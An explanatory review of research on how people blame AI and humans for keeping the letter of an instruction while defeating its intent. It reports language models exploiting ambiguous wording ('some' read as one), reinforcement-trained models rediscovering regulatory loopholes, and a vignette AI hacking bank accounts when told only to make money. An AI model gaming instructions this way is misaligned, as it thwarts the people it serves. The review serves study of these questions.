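# Whether people blame AI and humans differently for keeping the letter of an instruction and defeating its intent

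## What technical compliance is, and what it means to blame an AI more or less for it

Technical compliance means doing what an instruction says while defeating its purpose. People do this at home, at work and in court, and AI systems now do something that at least resembles it. People may blame a human and an AI to different degrees for such conduct, and which they blame more is a question for moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments.

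A parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child sets it on the table and goes on watching the film. Bridgers, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Loopholes* that this happened to their senior author. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) describe a similar case with an AI in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to keep as many pencils as it could but also to comply with the user. When the user asked for "some" pencils, the model replied that it would hand over one. In its written reasoning, it took "some" to mean the smallest quantity the word could cover.

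### The terms

The letter of an instruction is what its words literally require. Its spirit is what the person giving it wants to achieve. In the tablet example, the parent's words require the child to let go of the tablet, but the parent wants the film to stop. Technical compliance satisfies the letter and defeats the spirit. Open refusal, which the studies call non-compliance, means plainly not doing what the words require, as when the child keeps hold of the tablet.

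*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) sorts a large set of written responses into compliance, loopholes and non-compliance. Compliance fits the meaning the speaker intended. A loophole fits some possible meaning of the request but not the intended one. Non-compliance fits no possible meaning. The line between a loophole and non-compliance therefore depends on which meanings count as possible, and the more strained the reading, the closer technical compliance comes to plain refusal.

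Loophole use is a kind of technical compliance in which the agent understands what the speaker meant but chooses another possible reading. A three-year-old who sincerely thinks the parent objects to holding the tablet has technically complied but has not used a loophole.

AI researchers use the term specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Here it will mean an AI system doing this in a way its designers or users did not want. The definition doesn't require the system to understand anything, so it covers both a program that reaches a high score by accident and one that reads an instruction and twists it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of specification gaming. In the first, the designers state the objective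 badly and the agent pursues it as stated. In the second, the objective is fine but the agent exploits a flaw in its simulated world, as when agents trained to play hide-and-seek took advantage of errors in the simulator's physics. Only the first kind resembles the tablet case, where the instruction's words don't match its purpose.

### Whether a machine can use a loophole

*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) proposes that to use a loophole, a listener must consider several readings of a request and know which one the speaker intends. The listener must also see that the intended reading conflicts with their own goals, that a less plausible reading would serve those goals better, and that both complying and refusing have drawbacks. This would explain why children, by their parents' reports, start using loopholes at around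 five or six, when they understand other minds well enough. It also explains why understanding should matter for blame, since someone who pretends to misread a request has decided to thwart the speaker, whereas someone who honestly misreads it is careless at worst.

Murthy and colleagues argue that it is probably anthropomorphism to say a machine "cheats" when it games its specification. A system built to maximise a score maximises exactly that score, and the designer later discovers that the score was the wrong one. They compare calling this cheating to calling a collapsed bridge lazy for not wanting to stay up. The 2025 *Loopholes* paper repeats the comparison for "current machines".

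The bridge comparison works well for an agent that learns a video game from a numerical score, because that agent was never given instructions in words that it could misread, but it works less well for language models. Choi and colleagues tested each model's understanding directly by asking, in a separate multiple-choice question, whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models chose "more than one" every time, and the three that didn't were among the smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the eleven, yet it gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved much the same way.

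A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", written without a comma so that a player could group the terms in two ways. Choi and colleagues ran each card-game rule twice with the payoffs swapped, so that a model that always grouped the terms the same way would gain nothing on average. The better models tended to switch to the reading with the higher payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, but far from every time. A tax version of the test is harder to interpret because many models, when asked what the government would prefer, answered that it would prefer the taxpayer to pay less. In that case, there is no conflict between the government's and the taxpayer's preferences to exploit.

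There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The experimenters supplied the conflicting goal, and many models, including the Qwen family, mostly handed over more than one object. The models that did exploit "some" gave away one object whether they held ten or ten thousand, and whatever the object's price. One would expect a person to hand over more if each object were worth a cent. The paper takes no position on whether language models truly represent anyone's intentions, and it cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. The experiments do show that the same model can report the intended reading correctly and then act on the other. That meets the behavioural half of the definition of loophole use, but the experiments can't settle whether anything in the model amounts to choosing.

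Tomer Ullman, a Harvard cognitive scientist who co-wrote both loophole papers, told the journal *Science* in June 2026 that models cannot yet infer the spirit of what someone means from the literal words, according to Simanaitis's *Artificial Intelligence and Loopholes*. This is hard to reconcile with perfect scores on the "some" question, but he may well mean something much broader than choosing between two answers about one common word.

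The *Science* article covered an experiment with 72 simulated rule systems, reported in Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Thirty-two of the systems recreated real rules, on matters from airline tickets to drug patents, as they stood before regulators or companies closed known loopholes. Another 20 were invented and contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes into fictional worlds. A mid-sized open model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family took the rules and the scoring scheme as input and generated a strategy. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the strategy into actions and scored the result. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model toward strategies that scored well. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the setup added a rule forbidding it, and the cycle began again.

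The model was asked only to score highly, not to look for loopholes. For 61.25% of the historical fixes, it found a strategy that the real fix had blocked. In the airline environment, its plan included "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and skips the last leg.

News coverage emphasized training, but the same model with no training, sampled as many times, rediscovered 53.75%. Training raised the share by 7.5 points and made the strategies more precise, though a prompt that asked for a high score was enough to bring out most of what the trained model found. The findings are limited because everything took place in simulation, the researchers tested no closed frontier model, and Gemini also judged which strategies matched which fixes (it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs).

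The most interesting result for the question of blame is that the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative when Liu and colleagues asked it to critique its own strategies. The strategies are clearly technical compliance, but it is much less clear that they are loophole use. A model that doesn't flag a strategy may never have represented the rule's purpose, or it may just be bad at answering that kind of question.

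People can also deliberately use a model to look for loopholes in the law. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who say they used language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in the German legal system. If their claim holds up, it is evidence that models can find loopholes, but it is little evidence of what models do unprompted, because the researchers set out to find loopholes.

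### What counts as a measure of blame

Most experiments on these judgments ask participants to read and judge short stories, called vignettes. Participants' answers depend heavily on which question the researchers ask, and at least six different questions appear in this literature or closely related work.

- Blame asks whether the agent is at fault for the act.
- Wrongness asks about the act itself. A sincere misunderstanding can lead to a wrong act by an agent who deserves little blame.
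- Rule violation asks whether the agent broke the rule. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, describe work by Hannikainen and colleagues in which participants found people blameworthy for defeating the spirit of a law and, asked about the law itself, said that nobody had broken it.
- Expected trouble asks participants to predict how someone else will react. Bridgers and colleagues had adults say how much trouble a child would get into, on a four-point scale from "no trouble" to "a lot of trouble".
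- Causal responsibility asks whether the agent brought the outcome about. A falling bridge causes deaths, and nobody thinks it is at fault.
- Punishment asks what should happen to the agent afterwards.

When the agent is human, the answers to these questions usually move together closely enough that a researcher can use one as a rough proxy for another, except for the question about law-breaking. Doing this looks much riskier when the agent is an AI, though that is an inference and not a finding from these studies. The standard measure in research on human loopholes is how much trouble participants expect the agent to get into. A participant who expects no trouble for an AI may think it did nothing bad, or may think that software can't get into trouble. Questions about punishment have the same problem. Questions about causal responsibility can instead overstate blame, because a participant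 can say that the AI caused a harm without thinking it was at fault. The meaning of a finding that people "hold an AI responsible" therefore depends heavily on which question the participants answered.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

"Do people blame an AI less for technical compliance?" can mean two things. Write $B$ for the mean blame that participants assign to an agent for an act, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first meaning is a direct comparison for the same act, the agent difference:

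$$D = B(\text{AI, loophole}) - B(\text{human, loophole})$$

A negative value means the AI receives less blame. "Loophole" here means the technically compliant act in the vignette, regardless of what the AI may have understood.

The second meaning concerns what an agent gains by keeping to the letter when it could have refused outright. Call this gain leniency toward technical compliance, and compute it separately for each kind of agent:

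$$L(\text{agent}) = B(\text{agent, refusal}) - B(\text{agent, loophole})$$

If $L$ is 0, observers treat the loophole as being as bad as defiance. The asymmetry specific to technical compliance is $L(\text{AI}) - L(\text{human})$.

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the two can come apart:

| | Open refusal | Loophole | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| AI | 50 | 45 | 5 |
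| AI minus person | −30 | −15 | −15 |

In this imaginary example, observers blame the AI less than the person for exploiting the loophole, 45 against 60. But keeping to the letter of the instruction reduces the person's blame by 20 points and the AI's by only 5. These observers are lenient toward AI in general and give it very little credit for following the wording. A reader who saw only the loophole column would wrongly conclude that they are lenient specifically toward AI that exploits wording.

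Both results are −15 only because of the figures chosen. If the AI's refusal score were 65 instead of 50, its leniency would be 20, the same as the person's. The asymmetry would disappear, but the AI would still receive 15 points less blame for the loophole.

Leniency can be measured in points or as a proportion of the blame for refusing, and the two measures can disagree when scores are low. Suppose the AI had scored 40 for refusal and 30 for the loophole. Its leniency would be 10 points, half the person's, but both agents would have escaped a quarter of the blame they would have got for refusing. If observers blame machines little for anything, an AI's score has less room to fall, so an experiment that reported only the difference in points could mislead. In the table, the AI escapes a tenth of its blame and the person a quarter, so the asymmetry appears on both measures.

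$B$ also includes only the blame placed on the executor, the agent that carries out the instruction. Observers may place some of the blame on the instructor, the agent that gave the instruction, or on the company that built the system. A low $B$ for an AI could mean that people think little harm was done, think the machine didn't know what the instructor meant, or blame a human instead.

To measure the asymmetry, an experiment needs all four inner cells of the table, using the same story and the same scale. It should also include full compliance, to check whether participants blame either agent even when it does as asked. No published experiment appears to have done this. Research on human loopholes covers the person's row, and research that compares machines with people tends to cover a single column, so for now any estimate of the asymmetry has to be inferred from studies with different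 stories, scales and participants.

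## How people are blamed for loopholes in requests and in written rules

People expect someone who uses a loophole in an everyday request to get into less trouble than someone who refuses outright, but far more than someone who does as asked. The advantage over refusal mostly disappears when the conduct is itself wrong. In experiments on written rules, people blame someone who defeats a rule's purpose, but often deny that the person broke the rule.

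### Requests between people

Bridgers and colleagues first surveyed 260 parents, who said that 60% of the 425 children they described used loopholes or had once done so. The researchers then wrote nine stories based on the parents' anecdotes, each with three endings in which the child complied, refused or found a loophole. Fifty-five adults read one ending of each story and rated how much trouble the child would get into, on a scale from 0 to 3. The adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than refusal, and they expected the parent to be less upset and more amused.

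A pilot with 20 children had results in the same direction. Children under about six expected a loophole to reduce trouble by 0.61 points, and those between six and ten expected it to reduce trouble by 1.16, although with so few children the age difference could be chance. The older children could often explain what made the case special, and one said of a child in a story, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant."

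These stories came from ordinary family life, where little is at stake. Parece and colleagues suspected that when the wrong is serious, people would no longer blame someone less for using a loophole than for refusing outright. In their example, a man tells his unfaithful wife to stop seeing Bill, so she stops seeing Bill and starts seeing Ted. That seems at least as bad as telling him no.

To test the idea, researchers recruited 360 American adults and gave half of them neutral stories and the other half moral ones. Each participant read 12 stories about two adults, a speaker and a listener. The listener complied in four stories, used a loophole in four and openly refused in four. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much trouble the listener would get into with the speaker, how upset the speaker would be and how funny the speaker would find it.

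In one neutral story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen. In the loophole ending, he bounces his ball in the living room. In one of the moral stories, Finn takes a package from his neighbour's porch and a friend tells him to put it back. In the loophole ending, Finn puts it back and takes a different package home. In the refusal ending, he keeps the first package.

| Difference in expected trouble (0 to 10) | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
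|---|---|---|
| Loophole minus compliance | 4.30 | 5.06 |
| Refusal minus loophole | 1.14 | 0.25 |

The bottom row shows leniency toward technical compliance, measured by expected trouble instead of blame. This leniency was small even in the neutral stories, where participants expected refusal to bring 5.44 points more trouble than compliance, and a loophole to bring 1.14 points less than refusal, about a fifth of that difference. In the moral stories, the reduction was about a twentieth of the difference. Ratings of how upset the speaker would be followed the same pattern. Participants expected speakers to find loopholes somewhat funny in the neutral stories, but not in the moral ones.

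The discount for using a loophole instead of refusing was smaller in moral stories than in neutral ones because the trouble participants expected rose more for loopholes (2.01 points) than for refusal (about 1.1 points). Parece and colleagues mention that refusal may set a ceiling on how bad things can look, which would by itself account for some of this narrowing.

The remaining discount of 0.25 points was not statistically significant (p = .18). With a standard error of 0.18, the result is compatible with anything from a slight penalty for the loophole to a discount of about 0.6 points, but not with a discount as large as the one in the neutral stories.

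A second experiment, with 150 adults, put the loophole and the refusal side by side and asked which would get the listener into more trouble. Parece and colleagues report the answers as coefficients from a logistic regression, which are easier to read as probabilities. If $\beta$ is the coefficient, the probability that a participant picked the loophole as worse is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

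The loophole was judged worse than refusal in 15% of choices for neutral stories ($\beta$ = −1.700) and 32% for moral stories ($\beta$ = −0.748). About two thirds of choices in the moral stories therefore still judged refusal worse. The researchers had thought that people might find a moral loophole worse than defiance, and were surprised that they did not.

This can fit the first experiment, because a forced choice has no option for "about the same". Someone who thinks Finn's friend would be furious either way, but that ignoring him is slightly ruder, would rate both endings nearly the same and still pick refusal if they had to choose.

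These participants predicted how much trouble Finn would get into with his friend, who isn't the victim. They didn't say how much they themselves blamed him, and the two could differ in either direction. For example, a participant could despise Finn as a thief and still expect the friend not to mind.

The moral and neutral sets used different stories, so they may also have differed in something other than morality. Finn's neighbour loses one package whether Finn refuses or uses the loophole, whereas Omar's loophole at least gives his housemate a quiet kitchen. If the two sets differ in this way throughout, the discount may depend on how much the listener did of what the speaker wanted, with morality playing a smaller part. Parece and colleagues leave open whether the degree of harm explains their result. Testing moral stories in which the loophole does half as much harm as refusing would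 help to separate these explanations.

### Why the discount makes loopholes worth using

A minimal way to write down the trade-off that Bridgers and colleagues see behind loophole use is to give each possible action $a$ a value

$$U(a) = G(a) - T(a)$$

where $G$ is how far the action serves the listener's own goal and $T$ is the trouble it brings. The listener picks the action with the highest value.

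Compliance brings almost no trouble but gives up the goal. Refusal keeps the whole goal at the full price. A loophole usually keeps most of the goal and costs something in between, so it beats refusal when the trouble it saves exceeds the part of the goal it sacrifices:

$$T(\text{refusal}) - T(\text{loophole}) > G(\text{refusal}) - G(\text{loophole})$$

It must also beat compliance, which requires that the goal it preserves be worth more than the trouble it adds:

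$$G(\text{loophole}) - G(\text{compliance}) > T(\text{loophole}) - T(\text{compliance})$$

In the averages from Parece and colleagues, a neutral loophole gets the listener into 1.14 points less trouble than refusal and 4.30 points more than compliance. If we assume, artificially, that listeners value their goals in the same units as trouble, a loophole is worth choosing over refusal if it sacrifices less than 1.14 points of the goal, and over compliance only if it preserves more than 4.30 points. Omar probably meets the first condition easily, since a living room is about as good as a kitchen for bouncing a ball. Whether he meets the second depends on how much he wants to bounce it. In the moral stories the thresholds are 0.25 and 5.06 points, so to be worth choosing over refusal, a loophole has to give the listener nearly everything that refusal would.

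The model assumes the discount without explaining it. Bridgers and colleagues suggest three explanations: the child can feign confusion, the request has technically been met, and parents find the trick clever or funny. Parece and colleagues doubt the first, because nobody would believe that a teenager who puts on headphones but keeps playing music out loud had misunderstood "put some headphones on". They add that it would be circular to say that deniability works for neutral requests but not for moral ones because nobody could misunderstand a moral request. That would assume that the moral domain is special, which is what needs explaining.

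These experiments don't show whether people blame loopholes less because they doubt the listener understood or because a clever trick amuses them. The reason matters for other kinds of agent, since one that often misunderstands should get a larger reduction in blame if the reason is doubt, but might get none if it is amusement.

### Written rules and who deserves a ticket

The evidence suggests that when people judge fault, they give less weight to the wording of a written rule than to the wording of a request. One might expect the opposite, because a written rule applies to people its author has never met, and someone who defeats its purpose may not be defying anyone in particular.

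Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, define the spirit of a law as its perceived intention, because ordinary people often don't know what legislators had in mind. In their first experiment, 81 adults imagined driving on a rural road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, whose stated purpose was safety. One group imagined driving at 57 and the other at 87. In a second experiment, 61 adults saw a photograph of a car and imagined they had parked it across a painted line. The car stuck out toward a wall in one version and into the next parking space in the other.

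| Conduct | Illegal | Violated the law's intention | Should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 57 | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Driving at 87 | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parking across the line, toward a wall | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parking across the line, into a space | 93% | 97% | 97% |

Large majorities in every group thought the drivers had acted illegally, but participants' views on whether they deserved a ticket differed sharply and varied with their views on the law's intention. Driving at 87 is a much more serious offence than driving at 57, so the first result could mean that people forgive small breaches. To address this, Garcia and colleagues designed the parking experiment so that the car crosses the line in both photographs. Half the participants still thought the harmlessly parked car deserved a ticket, so the letter of the law had some influence on their judgments.

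In a third experiment, 122 adults considered driving at 80 in a 65 zone to get home before dark, leaving a $500 fee off a tax return, and keeping eight trout where the limit was six. The more strongly participants thought the conduct violated the law's intention, the more they favoured a penalty (correlations of .37 to .67). This link was equally strong whether they judged themselves or someone else.

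All this evidence concerns conduct that breaks the letter of a rule. It shows that people find little fault with such conduct when it doesn't hurt the rule's purpose, but not that they find much fault with someone who follows the letter and defeats the purpose. Garcia and colleagues later tested that case directly and report that people do find such an actor culpable. They repeated the finding with a "stand-your-ground" law. Their first three experiments used the ticket as a proxy for blame.

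Judgments of moral blame follow the same pattern. Parece and colleagues describe work by Hannikainen and colleagues in which participants did not blame people who broke the letter of a rule without violating its spirit.

### Whether the agent broke the rule

Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about whether a rule's words settle what it forbids. H. L. A. Hart held that a rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, with no need to ask what the rule is for. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought it obvious that the rule doesn't forbid it.

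Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how ordinary people apply a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. They told 272 volunteers, most of them Brazilian, that a restaurant had banned dogs to spare its customers a nuisance, and then described various arrivals. Of those who judged a quiet dog, 90% said it broke the rule, although they thought it hardly bothered anyone. Only 27% said a robot dog broke it, although participants rated the robot almost as bothersome as a badly behaved real dog. Participants did not always follow the wording, and they divided almost evenly over whether a guide dog broke the rule.

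Their next experiment used four rules, which covered shoes in a flat, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. It varied separately whether someone broke the letter of the rule and whether they defeated its spirit. For example, if John bans shoes in his flat to keep the floors clean, a friend who tries on a brand new pair there breaks only the letter, while one who walks in with muddy bare feet technically complies but defeats the spirit. Across the four rules, the probability that participants called conduct a violation was .62 when it broke only the letter and .22 when it defeated only the spirit. The result was the same among participants with legal training.

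*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) found the same preference for the letter over the spirit across 15 field sites. The strength of this preference varied widely because moral opinions of the act influenced verdicts more in some cultures than in others. Legal experts were more likely than laypeople to set their moral opinions aside.

Hannikainen and colleagues also suggest that people give weight to a rule's wording because it helps them reach the same verdict as others. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree on what its words mean. When pairs of people played a game that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without communicating, they leaned further toward the literal meaning. The paper's studies had 5,794 participants in all.

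Someone who follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose can be at fault even when most people say she didn't break the rule. Struchiner and colleagues found that this split between blame and rule violation depends partly on how many questions the researcher asks. They gave 364 people clear cases and had them rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the agent broke the rule. Some participants also rated whether the agent was morally blameworthy.

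| Agreement that the agent broke the rule (1 to 7) | Broke only the letter | Defeated only the spirit |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| With a question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

When participants were not asked separately about blame, their preference for the letter of the rule disappeared. A participant who can answer only one question seems to use it to give an overall opinion of the conduct. Adding the blame question made people more willing to say that someone harmless had broken the rule (the left-hand column), but it made almost no difference for someone who had technically complied, whose average rating stayed a little below the midpoint either way.

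Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations for this, and their data fit both. People's ordinary concept of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose, or it may include only the wording, with moral feelings interfering when they apply it.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, different groups judged 24 borderline cases. One group rated whether the agent broke the rule, another whether the agent's conduct matched the rule's wording, and a third whether the agent was blameworthy. Their answers could differ widely. In a case about drinking and driving, the average rating was 6.71 out of 7 for blame, 3.90 for breaking the law, and 2.67 for matching its wording.

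### Time, motive and knowledge

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), ran six experiments on what leads people to judge rule violations by the letter or the spirit of the rule. One tested how response time affected the judgments of 359 adults. Participants read about a rule and someone's conduct, then said whether that person violated the rule. Some had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait at least fifteen seconds and write a short explanation.

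| Share who said the agent violated the rule | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Broke only the letter | 52% | 67% |
| Defeated only the spirit | 43% | 26% |
| Both | 94% | 96% |

Technical compliance thus looks more like a violation at first glance than on reflection. Extra time may not fully explain the difference, because the participants who waited also saw the rule and the conduct again beside the question, which could have drawn their attention to the wording. Surveys that require people to explain their answers will therefore tend to yield more lenient judgments of technical compliers, at least on whether they broke the rule.

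The bottom two rows also show that keeping to the letter makes a very large difference to this verdict. Even under time pressure, fewer than half the participants condemned the technical complier, while nearly everyone condemned the person who broke both the letter and the spirit. The lower rate is not evidence that participants blamed the technical complier less. In another experiment, with 213 adults, Flanagan and colleagues measured blame and rule violation separately, using several questions for each. People who blamed an agent more were usually also more likely to say that the agent had broken the rule, but there was practically no such link in cases of technical compliance.

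The spirit of a rule also counts much more when people approve of it. Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 law students in Ireland rules with either a decent or a wicked purpose. One rule, for instance, allowed only trained personnel into a nuclear power plant's control room, either for safety or to hide inhumane experiments. Students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone who kept to the letter of the rule but defeated its spirit had violated it. The average was 3.96 for decent purposes and 2.30 for wicked ones, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for people who had broken neither letter nor spirit. The rule-maker's intent carried little weight by itself. Students' disapproval of the agent statistically accounted for the difference, and they seem to have been judging whether the agent had done something bad.

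In a further experiment, 168 students judged people who had broken the letter of a rule, such as a blind man who took a well-behaved guide dog where dogs were banned. The students were much readier to say that these people had broken the rule if the story included an unrelated reason to disapprove of them, such as the man's cruelty to his dog, with the rating rising from 2.60 to 4.37. For people who had kept to the letter, such as a performer with an unruly pet monkey, such details raised the rating only from 3.14 to 3.49, which could be chance. Keeping to the letter seems to protect disliked people from being judged to have broken the rule.

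A study of 404 adults tested whether knowing a rule's purpose affects how people judge someone who gets around it. Participants read about a headmaster who bans phones from the classroom and a pupil, Jill, who texts her friends on a new Apple Watch. Some read that Jill knew what the rule was for, and others that she didn't. The researchers also varied whether the purpose was easy to guess (making pupils pay attention) or hard to guess (reducing envy of other pupils' accessories). Participants rated Jill's violation of the rule on a scale from 1 to 4.

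Participants' judgments depended on whether the agent could have guessed the purpose, but whether the agent actually knew it made no detectable difference. When the purpose was easy to guess, agents who kept the letter but defeated the spirit averaged 2.80 if they knew the purpose and 2.78 if they didn't. Participants thought breaking only the letter was clearly worse than defeating only the spirit when the purpose was obscure, but slightly less bad when it was obvious.

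Most of that reversal came from greater tolerance of people who broke only the letter of a rule. When the rule's purpose was obvious, their ratings fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while ratings of people who obeyed the letter but defeated the purpose rose by 0.1 to 0.2. A follow-up with 1,204 adults again found that an obvious purpose helped to excuse breaking only the letter, but found no reliable change for those who obeyed only the letter. There is therefore fairly good evidence that an obvious purpose makes people more lenient toward harmless rule-breakers, but weak evidence that it makes them harsher toward people who exploit the wording.

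Participants judged only whether Jill violated the rule, so these results don't show that knowledge is irrelevant to blame. Someone could think she violated the rule equally in both versions and still blame her more when she knew exactly what purpose she was defeating.

### What the pattern requires of an agent

Every agent in these vignettes was human. Any inference from them to an AI assumes that observers see the AI roughly as participants saw Omar, Finn and Jill.

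The discount for loopholes in requests depends on the most assumptions about the agent. It is measured relative to refusal, so observers have to believe that the agent could have refused. They also have to think the request threatened some aim of the agent's own, since otherwise the loophole would protect nothing. The speaker's annoyance must also have consequences for the agent, because participants rated that annoyance. If people picture an AI as unable to refuse, or as indifferent to anyone's annoyance, the 1.14-point discount that Parece and colleagues measured is weak evidence of how they would judge it.

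Blaming an agent for exploiting a loophole in a written rule requires fewer conditions than blaming it for exploiting one in a request. No particular speaker has to be angry, and the agent doesn't need a relationship with anyone. But observers still have to see the agent as an appropriate target for blame, and presumably as able to understand the rule's purpose.

People judge whether an agent broke a rule mainly by the rule's wording, what happened and whether the rule's purpose was obvious. What Jill actually knew did not change these judgments. They should therefore carry over to an AI more easily than other judgments, although moral opinions of the agent might still shift them. If they do carry over, researchers who asked only whether an AI and a person had broken the rule could find no difference between them, even if participants blamed one far more than the other.

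## An AI and a person told to make money, who hack bank accounts to do it

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran the closest published experiment to a direct comparison. They found that people blamed an AI less than a person for hacking a bank in response to a request to make money. The difference was about 20 points out of 100 when the request specified only the goal, and about 40 when it also specified the crime. The experiment is part of a series in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* on how people assign cause and blame when a human and an AI both contribute to a harm.

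There seems to be no published experiment in which people judge an AI and a person for exploiting the same loophole. Searches covering loopholes, malicious compliance, literal obedience and reward hacking (a common name for specification gaming by a system that learns from a score) found none, but they weren't exhaustive.

Several related studies don't measure blame. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how readily AI models game a specification in eight settings, three of them coding tasks. Choi and colleagues tested whether models exploit ambiguous wording. Both studies cover what models do rather than what people think of them.

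In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 participants read replies that didn't fit the statements they answered. About half believed the replies came from an AI, and the rest believed they came from a human. Participants could attribute each odd reply to irony, politeness or a misunderstanding, and they chose misunderstanding 455 times for the AI and 177 times for the human. If people interpret an AI's overly literal compliance the same way, they may think the AI made a mistake where they would think a person was exploiting a loophole.

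### The stories

In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 adults from the UK and the US read one story online. Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a powerful AI system, asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options, decides on its own that hacking is the best one, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The story makes clear that Henry never asked for a crime.

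Participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without Henry and how likely without the AI. Because the scales were separate, a participant could blame both heavily.

The AI's average blame score was 78.4 and Henry's was 45. The scores are for different acts, because Henry made a vague request and the AI hacked bank accounts. The difference is therefore not evidence that people blame machines more than humans.

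The second study, with about 160 new participants, varied how much Henry decided. Some read the original story with the added detail that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign. Others read that Henry told the AI to make money "by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank". In a third version, Henry only mentioned his political ambitions and his need for funds, and the AI developed its own plan to gain influence by acquiring money.

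Average blame for the AI was 47 when Henry ordered the crime, 74 when he gave only the goal and 73 when the AI chose the goal too. Carro and Lagnado had expected blame to rise with each choice left to the AI, but it rose only when the AI chose the crime. An AI that games its specification also chooses its own means, so if this pattern generalises, blame for it should be closer to 74 than to 47. This is an inference, because no participant judged a case of gaming without a crime.

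The third study swapped the roles. Another 160 participants read about a human, Henry, who hacks the bank after an AI tells him to make money. In one version, the AI gives Henry only the goal, and he decides by himself to hack the accounts. In the other, the AI tells him to infiltrate them. In both versions, the AI's motive is to fund "its own political campaign".

The swap allows a comparison of an AI and a human who commit the same act, but the swapped story is stranger than the original. People ask AI systems for things all the time, but it is much less obvious why a man would hack bank accounts because an AI told him to make money. The story includes no reason for this and no mention of who ends up with the money, and participants may well have assumed that Henry wanted it for himself.

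### Blame for whoever did the hacking

The table gives average blame for the executor, which is the AI in the second study and Henry in the third. The last row and last column are differences calculated from the published averages.

| Blame for the executor (0 to 100) | AI | Human | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction gave only the goal | 73.75 | 93.93 | −20.18 |
| Instruction named the crime | 47.47 | 87.14 | −39.67 |
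| Reduction in blame when the instruction named the crime | 26.28 | 6.79 | 19.49 |

Carro and Lagnado found that the agent difference was negative and statistically significant in both cases (p < .001). An explicit order also lowered blame by about 26 points for the AI and 7 for the human, and each reduction was statistically significant.

The paper didn't test whether the AI's reduction is larger than the human's. The published standard deviations and sample sizes allow a rough check. For four independent groups, the standard error of the 19.49-point difference is

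$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{32.91^2}{54} + \frac{28.06^2}{56} + \frac{17.05^2}{78} + \frac{10.99^2}{82}} \approx 6.3$$

That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 32 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

A different scale might work better. The human who chose the crime himself averaged almost 94 out of 100, so many participants must have rated him at or near the maximum. Some of them may have thought that a man who robs a bank on his own initiative is much worse than one who does it on instruction, but had no room on the scale to show it.

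With only the goal given, the human fell about 6 points short of full blame and the AI fell 26 points short. With the order, the shortfalls were 13 and 53 points. The order roughly doubled both shortfalls, so by this measure it excused the AI and the human to about the same degree.

The asymmetry returns when the reduction is measured as a share of the original blame, because the order removed 36% of the AI's blame and only 7% of the human's. Neither way of counting is obviously right, so the claim that orders excuse machines more than people depends on how one reads the scale. Participants blamed the AI less than the human in both rows, however the reduction is counted.

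### How much the choice of question matters

The size of the agent difference also varied with what participants rated.

| AI executor minus human executor (points) | Only the goal | Crime named |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | −20.18 | −39.67 |
| Causing the losses | −13.20 | −22.22 |
| Foreseeing the losses | −11.82 | −23.65 |
| Likelihood of the losses without the executor | −3.51 | −7.57 |

Asking only about causation would have shown a gap about two thirds as large in the first column and a little over half as large in the second.

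The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. Participants thought the losses were unlikely without the executor, whether it was an AI or a human, but they still blamed the AI much less. A belief that the AI made less difference to what happened therefore can't explain the gap in blame.

Foresight might explain part of the difference in blame. Participants thought the human foresaw the losses more clearly than the AI did. They also rated the AI's foresight at 69 when it chose the crime and about 52 when Henry ordered it, although the AI carried out the hack itself in both cases. It's hard to see why an order would make the consequences of the hack less predictable. Perhaps participants decided how culpable the AI was and adjusted their other answers to fit, in which case the foresight ratings partly result from the blame judgment and can't explain it.

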